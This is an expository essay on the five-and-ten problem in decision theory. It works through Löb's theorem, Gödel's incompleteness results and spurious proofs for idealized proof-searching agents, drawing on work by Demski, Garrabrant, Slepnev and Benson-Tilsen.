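# The five-and-ten problem and the chicken rule, analysed from outside the agent's own theory

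## Proving things inside a theory and proving things about it

In the five-and-ten problem, a puzzle in decision theory, an agent must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Only the money matters, yet the agent may still take the five. The agent is a computer program that can read its own source code and decides by searching for mathematical proofs about what each choice would bring. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the obstacles to formalising agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses the puzzle to show how hard it is for an agent to evaluate an action when it can deduce that it will not take that action. One repair, the chicken rule, tells the program to immediately take any action it proves it will not take.

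Whether the repair works depends on the formal theory in which the program searches for proofs. The argument that it works assumes that this theory is free of contradictions, or that its theorems are true, and the theory cannot prove either about itself. Following the argument requires a little mathematical logic, mostly from work by Kurt Gödel in 1931 and Martin Löb in 1955.

### Peano arithmetic and its own proofs

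A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference, and a computer can check whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step follows the rules. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its axioms fix how zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication behave, and they include the principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property that a formula of arithmetic can express, so it has infinitely many axioms, but checking whether a sentence is one of them is routine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out.

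"PA proves P", in symbols PA ⊢ P, is a statement about PA, made from outside it, that a PA proof ending in P exists. Gödel discovered that arithmetic has a sentence expressing the same fact, because numbers can stand for formulas and proofs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* works through one such code. Every symbol gets a number, such as 1 for "0", 2 for "′" and 5 for "=". The formula 0 = 0 then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1, and multiplying successive primes raised to those powers gives 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every number splits into primes in only one way, so decoding is mechanical too. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2, or 0′, the numeral for one.

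A proof is a sequence of formulas, so it also gets a number. "The number x codes a PA proof of the sentence with number y" is then a relation between numbers that a computer can check and a formula of arithmetic can express. Adding "there is an x such that" in front gives a formula for provability. The notation □P abbreviates the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a PA proof of P". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes PA ⊢ P, which is our own assertion that a proof exists, from □P, which is a sentence that can itself appear as a line in a PA proof.

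A program is a string of symbols and a run of it is a sequence of states, so both can also be coded as numbers. "Program A returns 5" then amounts to the claim that some number codes a finished run of A with output 5. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* proves that even theories much weaker than PA can represent every computable function. So if an ordinary program finishes and returns 5, PA proves that it returns 5 and that it does not return 10.

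Three facts about □ do nearly all the work from here on. Logicians call them the derivability conditions.

- **D1.** If PA ⊢ P, then PA ⊢ □P. Whatever PA proves, PA also proves to be provable.
- **D2.** PA ⊢ □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). If "P implies Q" is provable and P is provable, so is Q.
- **D3.** PA ⊢ □P → □□P. If P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable.

D1 holds because any proof of P has a code number, and PA can confirm by plain calculation that this number codes a proof of P. D2 holds because writing the two proofs one after the other and adding Q as a last line gives a proof of Q. Proving D3 means carrying out the argument for D1 within PA. This is laborious, and the textbook omits the details, which by its estimate would take about a dozen pages.

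The list does not include □P → P, "if P is provable, then P is true". PA's theorems are in fact true of the natural numbers. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that, by Löb's theorem, PA proves □P → P only in the trivial case where it already proves P.

### Löb's theorem, with Gödel's as a special case

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H for which PA proves that H is equivalent to □H. Is H provable? Either answer seems to hang together: if H is provable it is true, and if it is unprovable it is false. Löb showed that H is provable, and he got there by proving something much more general:

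If PA ⊢ □P → P, then PA ⊢ P.

The proof also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma. For any property of code numbers that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence D such that PA proves D equivalent to "the code number of D has this property". The proof needs only this equivalence. People often describe D as a sentence about itself, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that this claims too much, since the lemma gives only a provable equivalence.

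Suppose that PA ⊢ □P → P. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → P). PA then proves the following lines.

1. □L → □(□L → P). *PA proves L → (□L → P); apply D1, then D2.*
2. □L → (□□L → □P). *D2 again, on the right-hand side.*
3. □L → □□L. *This is D3.*
4. □L → □P. *From lines 2 and 3.*
5. □L → P. *From line 4 and the supposition that □P → P.*
6. L. *Line 5 is what L is equivalent to.*
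7. □L. *D1 applied to line 6.*
8. P. *From lines 5 and 7.*

The pattern comes from an old paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If we assume the sentence is true, it follows from what it states that Santa Claus exists. This proves the conditional, which is the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. Löb's proof follows the same steps with "provable" in place of "true". A formula of arithmetic can define provability, though not truth, and the argument yields P only when PA already proves □P → P.

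The proof does not depend on whether P is plausible. If PA proves the sentence "if PA proves P, then P is true", then PA proves P. Such sentences are easy to find for programs that act on proofs, because finding a proof of P can lead the program to do what makes P true.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is a contradiction. The symbol ⊥ stands for a fixed absurdity, such as 0 = 1. The sentence □⊥ expresses that PA is inconsistent, and ¬□⊥, also written Con(PA), expresses that PA is consistent. In ordinary logic, ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. So if PA proves ¬□⊥, it also proves □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥. Therefore, if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. The same is true of every consistent theory that contains PA and has a mechanically checkable set of axioms.

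A corollary at least as important for proof-searching agents is that PA, if consistent, proves no sentence of the form ¬□P. A contradiction implies everything, so PA proves □⊥ → □P, and therefore ¬□P → ¬□⊥. A proof in PA that some sentence is unprovable would thus prove PA's consistency. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano et al., 2014), which studies programs that play the game after reading each other's source code, gives the example of a program that always defects. PA proves that the program defects, but not that "this program cooperates" is unprovable in PA. Proving that requires the additional axiom that PA is consistent.

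(There is a catch about wording. J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant of □ on which a proof of P counts only if no number smaller than its code number codes a proof of ¬P. If PA is consistent, the variant and the original apply to the same sentences, and still PA proves its own "consistency" in Rosser's version. Gödel's theorem is about provability in the standard formulation, and □ always has that meaning here.)

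### Consistent and still wrong

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. It is sound if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. A sound theory is consistent, since contradictions are false, but a consistent theory can be unsound. The usual example is PA + ¬Con(PA), which is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent.

This theory is consistent, provided that PA is. If adding □⊥ to PA led to a contradiction, then PA would prove ¬□⊥, and Gödel's theorem rules that out. The added axiom is nevertheless false, because it states that some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1, and no number does. For each of the numbers 0, 1, 2, and so on, the theory proves that the number is not such a code, but it also proves that such a code exists. No formal contradiction results, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of those facts. The structures that satisfy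 theories of this sort contain extra "nonstandard" elements beyond the ordinary numbers, and one of these serves as the code.

PA + ¬Con(PA) also proves that PA + ¬Con(PA) is inconsistent, since every PA proof is a proof in the larger theory too. So here is a consistent theory with the false theorem that it is inconsistent. An agent that searched for proofs in it would never run into a contradiction and could still act on falsehoods. (Such agents are not always hopeless. Barasz and colleagues remark that one of their cooperative programs, searching in PA + ¬Con(PA), still reaches mutual cooperation with a counterpart that searches in PA + Con(PA), although the two theories contradict each other.)

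A sequence of increasingly strong assumptions lies between the consistency of PA and its soundness. Adding Con(PA) to PA gives the theory PA+1. By Gödel's theorem, PA+1 does not prove its own consistency, so we can add that as a further axiom to get PA+2, and so on. The consistency of each theory can be expressed using PA's own □. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA refutes Con(PA), that is, when PA proves □⊥. This is written □□⊥, so the consistency of PA+1 is ¬□□⊥ and that of PA+2 is ¬□□□⊥, with one more □ at each step. Each statement implies the ones before it, by D3. Unless PA is unsound, it proves none of the converse implications.

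If PA is sound, the whole sequence is true. For instance, if □□⊥ were true, PA would prove □⊥, which is false. Consistency alone is not enough, as PA + ¬Con(PA) shows. If □ means provability in that theory, ¬□⊥ is true because the theory is consistent, but ¬□□⊥ is false because the theory proves its own inconsistency. An argument about an agent that relies on ¬□□⊥ therefore assumes strictly more than the consistency of the agent's theory, so it makes sense to ask how far along the sequence a given argument has to go.

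The usual justification for calling PA sound is a proof in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which suffice for all ordinary mathematics. ZFC's axiom of infinity implies that the set of all natural numbers exists. Using that set, one can define truth for sentences of arithmetic, check that each axiom of PA is true and that the rules of inference preserve truth, and conclude by induction on the length of proofs that every theorem of PA is true. The consistency of PA follows, as does every step of the ladder. PA cannot reproduce this argument because no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all the sentences of arithmetic, a result due to Alfred Tarski. ZFC's extra strength comes from the axiom of infinity, since ZFC without it is equivalent in proof-theoretic strength to PA, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

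Someone who doubts PA has little reason to accept the ZFC proof of PA's consistency, because the proof starts from stronger axioms and ZFC, if it is consistent, does not prove its own consistency either. For most mathematicians, who do not doubt PA, the proof is a good one, but it still relies on axioms that go beyond PA.

### An agent, its world and an oracle

The decision problems need only two programs. The agent program A takes no input and returns an action. The world program U runs A, or otherwise refers to it, and returns a payoff. In the simplest case, U returns the number of dollars that A takes. U may also refer to A more than once, for example when the payoff depends on both what A does and a prediction of what A does. A has the source code of both programs. A program can refer to its own source code by quining, which is the counterpart for programs of the diagonal lemma. A also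 has a formal theory S, usually PA, in which it searches for proofs, and from now on □ means provability in S.

A looks for sentences such as "A() = 10 → U() = 10", which means that if A returns 10, then U returns 10. The arrow is the material conditional of elementary logic. P → Q is false only when P is true and Q is false, so a conditional with a false "if" part is true whatever comes after the "then". Suppose that A in fact returns 5. Then "A() = 10 → U() = 10" is true, and so are "A() = 10 → U() = 0" and "A() = 10 → U() = 1,000,000". Everyday claims about what *would* have happened do not work like this. Someone who left the ten on the table would reject the claim that taking it would have brought nothing.

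The same thing happens with provability, which is what matters to the agent. If S proves that A does not return 10, then S proves "A() = 10 → U() = u" for every number u. Conversely, if S proves two conditionals that assign different payoffs to the same action, then S proves that A does not take that action, since U cannot return two values.

This causes trouble for any agent that is an ordinary program. If A halts and returns 5, PA can prove that it does by tracing the run, so PA also proves every conditional that begins "if A returns 10", including the absurd ones. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) avoids the difficulty by giving the agent a halting oracle, which correctly answers whether any given program ever stops and which no computer could implement. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a proposal on which an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed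 to.) Slepnev uses the oracle only as a provability oracle. To find out whether a theory S proves a statement P, the agent writes a program that goes through all the proofs of S in order and stops if it reaches a proof of P, then asks the oracle whether that program stops.

With the oracle, the agent needs no arbitrary limit on how long to search, and it gets a definite "no" where an unlimited search would run forever. The oracle also changes what S can prove about A. To follow a run of A step by step, S would have to derive the oracle's answers. S can derive a "yes", because by D1 a provable sentence is provably provable. A "no" corresponds to the sentence ¬□P, and by the corollary to Gödel's theorem a consistent S proves no sentence of that form. S can therefore fail to settle which action A takes, even though the action is completely determined.

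A reader of Slepnev's post suspected the argument was circular, because a halting oracle cannot cover programs that call the same oracle, and A is such a program. Slepnev replied that A queries the oracle only about proof searches, which are programs that don't call the oracle. The sentences under search do mention A, so S needs some axioms about how the oracle behaves, but weak ones seem to be enough, such as that the same query always gets the same answer. Another solution is to write each query "does S prove P?" as □P. *From halting oracles to modal logic* describes the method in three steps: write the program with oracle calls, use its source code to find a formula containing □ that its output must satisfy, and solve for the output using the logic of □ alone.

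### The agent's theory and the analyst's

The agent program A searches for proofs about itself in S. An analyst who studies A also proves things about it, but in a theory of their own, called the metatheory. Only the proofs in S affect what A does. The analyst can prove that A takes the ten even if S contains no such proof.

Confusing proofs inside a theory with proofs about it leads to convincing mistakes. One appears in the discussion under Slepnev's post, which proves that an agent with the chicken rule returns action 1 in a certain problem. A commenter observed that if S proved this, S would also prove that the agent does not return action 2, and the chicken rule would then make it return 2. The commenter concluded that any system that can carry out Slepnev's proof must be unsound. The observation is correct about S, but Slepnev's proof takes place in the analyst's theory and uses the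 premise that S is sound, which S cannot prove.

How strong the analyst's theory has to be depends on the case. PA together with Con(PA) was enough to show that PA does not prove that the always-defecting program cooperates. For an agent that searches in PA, Slepnev's proof is probably valid in something like ZFC, according to one reply to the objecting commenter. According to the same reply, an agent could just as well search in ZFC, but then the proof that it behaves well would have to deal with the soundness of ZFC.

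## An agent that takes five dollars because of a valid proof

Demski and Garrabrant write the five-and-ten problem as two short programs. The world program U pays ten dollars if the agent program A takes the ten and five if A takes the five. A searches for a proof, in its theory S, of a sentence that assigns a payoff to each action and gives the higher payoff to taking the five. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

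```
U:  if A = 10, return 10
    if A = 5, return 5

A:  search S for proofs of sentences of the form
        (A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),
    where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
    if some such sentence with x > y has a proof, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

Here "A = 5" is short for "A returns 5". In the original, A searches for a limited time. To keep the logic simple, let A have the provability oracle, so that its search has no limit, and let S be PA. Only three pairs (x, y) have x greater than y: (5, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 5). A therefore asks the oracle three questions and takes the ten if all three answers are no.

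PA proves nothing false, but that alone does not rule out a proof that taking the ten pays less than taking the five, even though one might expect three noes in a world as simple as U. "If A takes the ten, U pays 0" is a material conditional, so it is false only if A takes the ten, and whether A does so is still in question.

In fact A takes the five.

### The derivation

Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0:

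(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

PA proves each of the following lines.

1. □P → A = 5. *P is one of the sentences A searches for, and 5 > 0, so a proof of P makes A return 5.*
2. A = 5 → U = 5. *From the source code of U.*
3. A = 5 → ¬(A = 10). *A returns only one value.*
4. A = 5 → (A = 10 → U = 0). *From line 3, since a conditional with a false "if" part is true.*
5. A = 5 → P. *Lines 2 and 4 give the two halves of P.*
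6. □P → P. *From lines 1 and 5.*

Line 6 has the form that Löb's theorem requires. The next two lines are statements about PA and about the program, made from outside.

7. PA ⊢ P. *Löb's theorem, applied to line 6.*
8. A returns 5. *A proof of P exists, so the oracle answers yes.*

PA can reach the same conclusion. These last lines are again theorems of PA.

9. □P. *D1, applied to line 7.*
10. A = 5. *From lines 1 and 9.*
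11. U = 5. *From lines 2 and 10.*

So the failure is a theorem of the agent's own theory, and nobody needs a stronger one to predict it. Usually, getting from "PA proves that A returns 5" to "A returns 5" takes the assumption that PA is sound. Line 8 gets there without it, because A's action depends only on whether a proof of P exists, and Löb's theorem supplies one. The analyst doesn't even have to assume that PA is consistent. (An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including P, so A would take the five in that case too.)

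The proof does not assume that the agent can prove its own consistency, since Con(PA) appears in none of the eleven lines. This answers an objection raised in a discussion of *pitfalls with proofs*. A critic there held that Löb's theorem has no useful meaning for an agent unless the agent can prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem forbids. The reply was that the argument makes no such assumption.

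The proof also doesn't use the amount that U pays for taking the ten. Line 2 concerns the five, and line 4 holds whatever the ten is worth. If U paid a million dollars for the ten, the same proof would be valid and A would still take the five.

The oracle is not necessary either. An ordinary program that checked proofs one at a time, without a limit, would eventually reach a proof of P and return 5. Demski and Garrabrant accordingly state the result for an agent that searches for long enough. They call the error stable, meaning that the agent cannot correct it by learning or thinking more.

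There is a shorter way to see what has happened. PA proves that taking the ten pays ten, so it also proves that P can hold only if A does not take the ten. That makes P equivalent, in PA, to the sentence A = 5. The other two sentences that would make A take the five both include the claim that taking the five pays ten. Each of them contradicts the source code of U on both actions at once, so each could hold only if A took neither bill, and PA refutes that. What remains is

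PA ⊢ (A = 5) ↔ □(A = 5).

A takes the five exactly when PA proves that it does. Henkin asked whether sentences of this kind, which are equivalent to their own provability, are provable. Löb's theorem shows that they are, so A takes the five.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a forum post, reduces the agent to the same rule and gives an example with higher stakes. The agent chooses between drinking coffee, worth 1, and killing itself, worth −100. Its rule is to kill itself if it can prove that it will, and to drink the coffee otherwise. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. Written this way, the rule is plainly bad, since a proof that the agent will do something is no reason to do it. This is harder to see in Demski and Garrabrant's version, where the same rule looks like a comparison of payoffs.

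### A true sentence and a bad choice

P is true. A takes the five and U pays five, so the first half holds. A does not take the ten, so the "if" part of the second half is false, and that half holds too. Soundness does not protect the agent, because the agent goes wrong without using a false theorem.

Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of P a spurious proof. The agent takes the five because it can prove that the ten would pay badly, and it can prove that because it takes the five. In settings that rely less on proofs, they use the term "spurious counterfactuals". *Spurious Counterfactuals*, a LessWrong entry, defines these as spuriously low evaluations of an action, which an agent can prove only because they are self-fulfilling. "Spurious" therefore describes how an agent uses such a sentence and does not imply that the sentence is false or the proof invalid.

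If S is sound, the agent is still right about the payoff of the action it takes. Suppose that A takes the five after proving a sentence with payoffs x and y. Soundness makes "A = 5 → U = x" true, and A does take the five, so U = x. The proof can therefore mislead the agent only about the action it does not take, by making the agent underrate that action.

In this problem consistency is enough for that. PA proves A = 5 and U = 5, so a proof that taking the five pays 0 or 10 would produce a contradiction. Of the nine sentences that fit the pattern, a consistent PA proves exactly three, those with x = 5 and y equal to 0, 5 or 10. All three are true. The one with y = 10 is how any onlooker would describe the problem, and PA proves it from the source code of U. This sentence doesn't contradict P, because the two together imply only one thing about A, that it doesn't take the ten.

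According to Demski and Garrabrant, the onlooker is entitled to prefer y = 10 even if all three sentences are true, because an onlooker sees the problem as a function of the agent. We can replace A with a program that always returns 10 and observe that U then pays ten. To do this, we must already have divided the world into an agent and a world with an agent-shaped hole in it, and they consider making that division most of the work. A has no such division to use. It looks for sentences about its own program, and PA refutes "A returns 10" for that program.

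This makes the agent's question harder than most questions about what would have happened. We can ask what would follow if the sun suddenly went out, because that supposition is false but not contradictory, whereas it is logically impossible for A to take the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call such impossible suppositions counterlogicals and note that most accounts of counterfactual reasoning do not cover them.

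People have no comparable trouble with the ten-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that someone who knows they will take the ten might imagine taking the five and predict something absurd, such as that they would have to be blind. They still take the ten, because the absurd prediction is about the worse option, whereas A's is about the better one. Demski and Garrabrant think we do not yet understand why people so rarely end up in A's position.

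### Who noticed it

Agents of this kind date back to Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). Slepnev's agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, that a given action implies a given payoff. It then takes the action with the highest payoff it has found. Most of the theorems it finds have false "if" parts, since the agent takes only one action. Slepnev pointed out that the theorem with the highest payoff must nevertheless turn out correct, because the agent makes its "if" part true by acting on it. This guarantee covers only the action taken and leaves open whether the theorems about the other actions are a guide to what those actions would have yielded.

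A commenter on the post found a case where they are not, although for a different kind of agent, one that assigns probabilities to sentences and maximises expected payoff. Suppose action 1 yields 1000 and action 2 yields 5. The part of the agent that supplies the probabilities gives 99% to "action 1 implies a payoff of 1" and 99% to "action 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent takes action 2, and both sentences are true. Checking how often false sentences get high probabilities would therefore not expose the fault. The commenter did not think an agent relying on proofs had this problem.

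Another commenter spelled out an argument that supports this optimism for Slepnev's 2010 agent. If S proved two different payoffs for the rejected action, it would prove every payoff for it, including one high enough to make the agent take it. So if S is consistent and the search is long enough to find these proofs, S cannot prove both a true and a spurious payoff for an action the agent rejects. A lacks this protection because it acts on a single sentence with x greater than y and does not check whether S also proves a better payoff for the ten. However, the 2010 agent cannot use the argument to predict its own choice, because the argument assumes that S is consistent.

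In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Slepnev (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first pointing out that spurious proofs are a problem for agents like these. Slepnev contributed a concrete agent that goes wrong when someone gives it a spurious but valid proof. In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, a note from a December 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Fallenstein traces the problem to the comparison between actions.

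Fallenstein contrasts Slepnev's agent with a design by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, in which an agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves a fixed goal. This agent never has to evaluate an action it does not take, so spurious claims about such actions cannot mislead it. Suppose its goal in the five-and-ten problem is a payoff of at least 7. If its theory is sound, it never takes the five because of a proof, since the proof would have to show that the five pays at least 7, and taking the five would make that claim false. The difficulty appears once the agent has to show that one action is better than another.

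### Why A does not prove the opposite

Let Q be the sentence "A = 5 → U = 0, and A = 10 → U = 10", which ranks taking the ten above taking the five. The usual objection to the derivation is that PA seems able to prove Q by the same steps.

The derivation for P starts from □P → A = 5, which PA can prove from the source code. The counterpart for Q would be □Q → A = 10, but the source code doesn't support it, because A takes the ten only when there is no proof of any of three particular sentences. "A = 10" therefore amounts to three claims of the form ¬□, and a consistent PA proves no sentence of that form.

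The difference persists even if U is changed to pay nothing for the five and ten for the ten. To take the five, A would now need a proof that the five pays 5 or 10. Together with the source code of U, this would give a proof that A does not take the five, and therefore a proof of some sentence of the form ¬□. If PA is consistent, there is no such proof, so A takes the ten. The analyst has to assume Con(PA) to show this, and PA cannot prove that A takes the ten. In the original problem, the analyst needed no assumption to show that A takes the five.

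*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, another forum post, raises a more careful version of the objection. It accepts that P may be provable but denies that this makes the agent take the five, because the agent might first find a proof that favours the ten, then stop and take the ten. To prove □P → A = 5, the agent would have to prove that no proof favouring the ten comes earlier. The post attributes the mistake to confusing "P is provable in the theory" with "the agent's search finds a proof of P before anything else stops it".

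The distinction is sound and is decisive for some agents, but not for Demski and Garrabrant's, which has no instruction about proofs that favour the ten and so does not stop for one. With an unlimited search, its line 1 requires only that P be provable. Comments under Slepnev's 2010 post had already made this point about programs that play the prisoner's dilemma. Knowing that a suitable proof exists is enough to know what a program does if it takes one particular action whenever there is such a proof, but if it compares both actions evenhandedly, one must also know that no conflicting proof interferes.

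The forum post anticipates this answer and calls it disappointing. It argues that an agent that looks only for reasons to take the five is a strange one, doomed by its programmer to take at most five dollars, so it's no surprise that it does badly. This is partly right, since A takes the five however much the ten is worth. But the design is less contrived than it looks. Fallenstein describes a class of agents called meliorizers, which have a fallback option and depart from it only if they can prove, within some time limit, that another action is better. This is a sensible policy for an agent that can't prove that any action is the best. A meliorizer with the ten as its fallback and the five as its alternative has the same structure as A and the same weakness.

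Demski and Garrabrant also concede that they "slightly cheated". Their agent favours the five only because it takes the five on finding a proof and the ten by default. They consider a more evenhanded agent, which looks for any proof about what the two actions pay and takes whichever one the proof shows to pay more. This agent may well take the ten, but its choice depends on the order in which it searches for proofs.

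## Agents whose proof search is fed or known in advance

Demski and Garrabrant's evenhanded agent acts on the first proof it finds that ranks the two actions, so the order of its search can determine its action. *AI cooperation in practice*, by Cousin it (Slepnev's username on the forum LessWrong), describes a very small program with the same feature. The program searches for a proof that it returns 1 and, if it finds one, returns 1. Otherwise it does the same for 2 and then for 3, and if all three searches fail it returns 0.

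The program returns 1. The argument is simpler with a provability oracle than with the original's limits on proof length. If PA proves that the program returns 1, then the program returns 1, because that search comes first. PA can prove this conditional from the source code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that the program returns 1. The argument does not work for 2, because PA, if consistent, cannot rule out a proof that the program returns 1. If we swapped the first two searches, the program would return 2.

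That program has no payoffs to compare. Slepnev and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen each studied agents that do have them, and in both cases how the agent gets its proofs determines its action.

### A searcher that accepts only one proof

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent in which one program finds the proof and another acts on it. The agent program A receives a proof P as input and checks it. If P validly proves that some action is the best available, A takes that action. Otherwise A decides in some other way, which Slepnev does not specify.

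A proof P about what A does when given P would have to quote itself in full, which no proof can do. Slepnev therefore adds a program Q that generates the proof. The proof can then refer to "A(Q())", the action that A returns when it receives Q's output, by including only the source code of Q, which is short.

```
U:     if A(Q()) = 1, return 5
       otherwise return 10

A(P):  if P is a valid proof, for some a and u, of
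           (A(Q()) = a → U = u) and (A(Q()) ≠ a → U ≤ u),
       return a
       otherwise decide in some other way

Q:     go through all proofs in order
       return the first one that proves X
```

X is the sentence "(A(Q()) = 1 → U = 5) and (A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U ≤ 5)". In words, action 1 gives 5, and any other action gives at most 5. X and Q mention each other, which quining makes possible.

On a first reading of U, X looks false, since any other action gives 10. But PA proves it, by the following steps.

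1. □X → Q returns a proof of X. *Q goes through all proofs, so it reaches one if there is one.*
2. □X → A(Q()) = 1. *The proof is valid and has the form that A accepts, with a = 1 and u = 5.*
3. □X → U = 5. *From line 2 and the source code of U.*
4. □X → X. *Line 3 gives the first half of X. By line 2, the second half has a false "if" part.*

PA proves X by Löb's theorem. So Q finds a proof, A checks it and takes action 1, and U returns 5. All three are ordinary programs without an oracle, and the analyst does not need to assume PA is consistent.

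A appears to be careful, because it accepts a recommendation only with a valid proof that compares the recommended action with every alternative. PA also proves, directly from the source code of U, that action 2 gives 10 and any other action gives at most 10. If we replaced Q by a program that searched for a proof of that sentence, A would take action 2. Both proofs would be valid, and they would not contradict each other, because each is about what A does with the output of a different searcher.

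In the comments, Vladimir Nesov, one of the people who had asked Slepnev for a worked example, pointed out two features of Q. It accepts only a spurious argument and skips the natural ones, whereas an ordinary proof search would accept any suitable proof. The agent also acts on whatever Q finds. Together, these features make it provable that a proof of X would make X true, which is what Löb's theorem requires.

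The construction works for any action a with true payoff u. We can build a searcher for "a gives u, and anything else gives at most u", and the same four steps show that the agent takes a. Slepnev concluded that a proof searcher can be unsafe for an agent to use even if it is guaranteed to return valid arguments.

### The same failure by accident

Nobody needs to design Q maliciously. Slepnev considers a world program that runs a long and complicated computation before it returns the 10. This lengthens any genuine proof that action 2 is best, because the proof has to establish what U returns at the end of that computation. The proof of X stays about the same length, since it shows that A takes action 1 and can ignore the other branch of U.

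Suppose that the designers of a proof searcher try to save time by making it look first at the actions likely to have shorter proofs. It may look at action 1 first, find the spurious proof and stop. Slepnev adds that if the long computation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent might still take action 1 because of the spurious proof, but action 1 would then be the right choice. Someone who checked only whether the agent chose well would not notice anything wrong.

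*A model of UDT without proof limits* indicates roughly how large the difference in length has to be. The agent there first finds a provable payoff for each action, using proofs of length at most L. It then searches all proofs of length up to 10^L for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action, as the chicken rule requires. Suppose the first step produced a spurious proof that taking the ten pays 0. A proof has to state what it proves, so L is probably greater than the length of U's source code. In a simple problem, the second search is then easily long enough to find the honest proof that the ten pays 10. The two proofs together refute "A takes the ten", so A takes it, which cannot happen if its theory is sound. According to the post, the agent does fail when spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than the honest ones, and someone could probably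 construct such a problem. A natural way to start constructing one seems to be to put a long enough computation in one branch of U.

Slepnev's warning is not a theorem, because the derivation of X relies on line 1, which does not carry over to a searcher that might stop at a different proof first. A commenter asked whether a world program could be written so that an agent that lists proofs by length always finds a particular spurious one first, and whether an agent that puts sentences to an oracle one at a time could be misled in a similar way. Slepnev did not know the answer to either question. Another reader proposed a series of world programs to answer the first question, and Slepnev objected that, with an early one, the agent could find a different proof sooner.

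### A search order that PA can read off

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents for which this uncertainty disappears. It starts with the five-and-ten argument for an agent A that looks for a proof of each action's payoff and then compares the payoffs. It marks the steps that infer "A finds that proof" from "there is a proof". These steps require PA to prove, for example, that A's search would reach a proof of "the ten pays 0" before any proof that the ten pays something else.

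Benson-Tilsen builds this knowledge into the agent. A has finitely many actions a₁, a₂ and so on. The payoff depends only on the action, with U = uᵢ if A takes aᵢ, and for each action PA proves the true conditional "A = aᵢ → U = uᵢ". A has a provability oracle and a fixed list of the possible payoffs for each action.

```
A:  for each action aᵢ in turn:
        for each possible payoff y, in the order listed for aᵢ:
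            if PA proves "A = aᵢ → U = y",
                store y for aᵢ and move on to the next action
    return the action with the highest stored payoff
    (in a tie, the one with the highest number)
```

In a world this simple, A could instead work out the payoff U would give some other program that always returned aᵢ, and it would get correct answers. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges this but still uses sentences about A itself, because the purpose is to understand agents that can, for instance, recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

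Let fᵢ, the agent's first guess, be the first payoff on the list for aᵢ. Lemma 4.1 states that A stores either fᵢ or the true payoff uᵢ for each action aᵢ. The rest of the list has no effect. PA proves the true conditional, so the search for aᵢ stops at uᵢ at the latest. Suppose it stops earlier, at some other payoff. Then PA proves two different payoffs for aᵢ, so it proves that A does not take aᵢ and therefore proves every payoff for aᵢ, including fᵢ. Since fᵢ is first on the list, the search stopped there.

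The proof of the lemma can be carried out in PA and does not assume that PA is sound or even consistent. It also shows that if fᵢ is a wrong payoff, meaning that it differs from uᵢ, then A stores fᵢ exactly when PA proves that A does not take aᵢ.

### The five and the ten again

Action 1 is taking the five and action 2 is taking the ten, so u₁ = 5 and u₂ = 10. A takes the ten in a tie. We write the first guesses as a pair, with the guess for the five first.

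With first guesses (5, 0), A takes the five for the same reason as Demski and Garrabrant's agent. The first guess for the five is correct, so A stores 5 for it in any case. If PA proves that A does not take the ten, A stores 0 for the ten and takes the five. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore does prove that A does not take the ten.

With first guesses (0, 0), A takes the ten. If PA proves that A does not take the five, A stores 0 for the five and either 0 or 10 for the ten. Ties go to the ten, so A takes the ten in both cases. Löb's theorem again applies, so PA proves that A does not take the five, and A takes the ten after storing the spurious payoff of 0 for the five. As in Slepnev's twist, a spurious proof helps the agent make the right choice. If ties went to the five, the same first guesses would lead A to take the five.

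The table covers all the first guesses that use the payoffs 0, 5 and 10.

| First guess for the five | First guess for the ten: 0 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes the ten | takes the ten | takes the ten |
| 5 | takes the five | takes the ten | takes the ten |
| 10 | takes the five | takes the ten | takes the ten |

A takes the five only if its first guess for the ten is lower than both the first guess and the true payoff for the five. As before, the true payoff for the ten does not matter.

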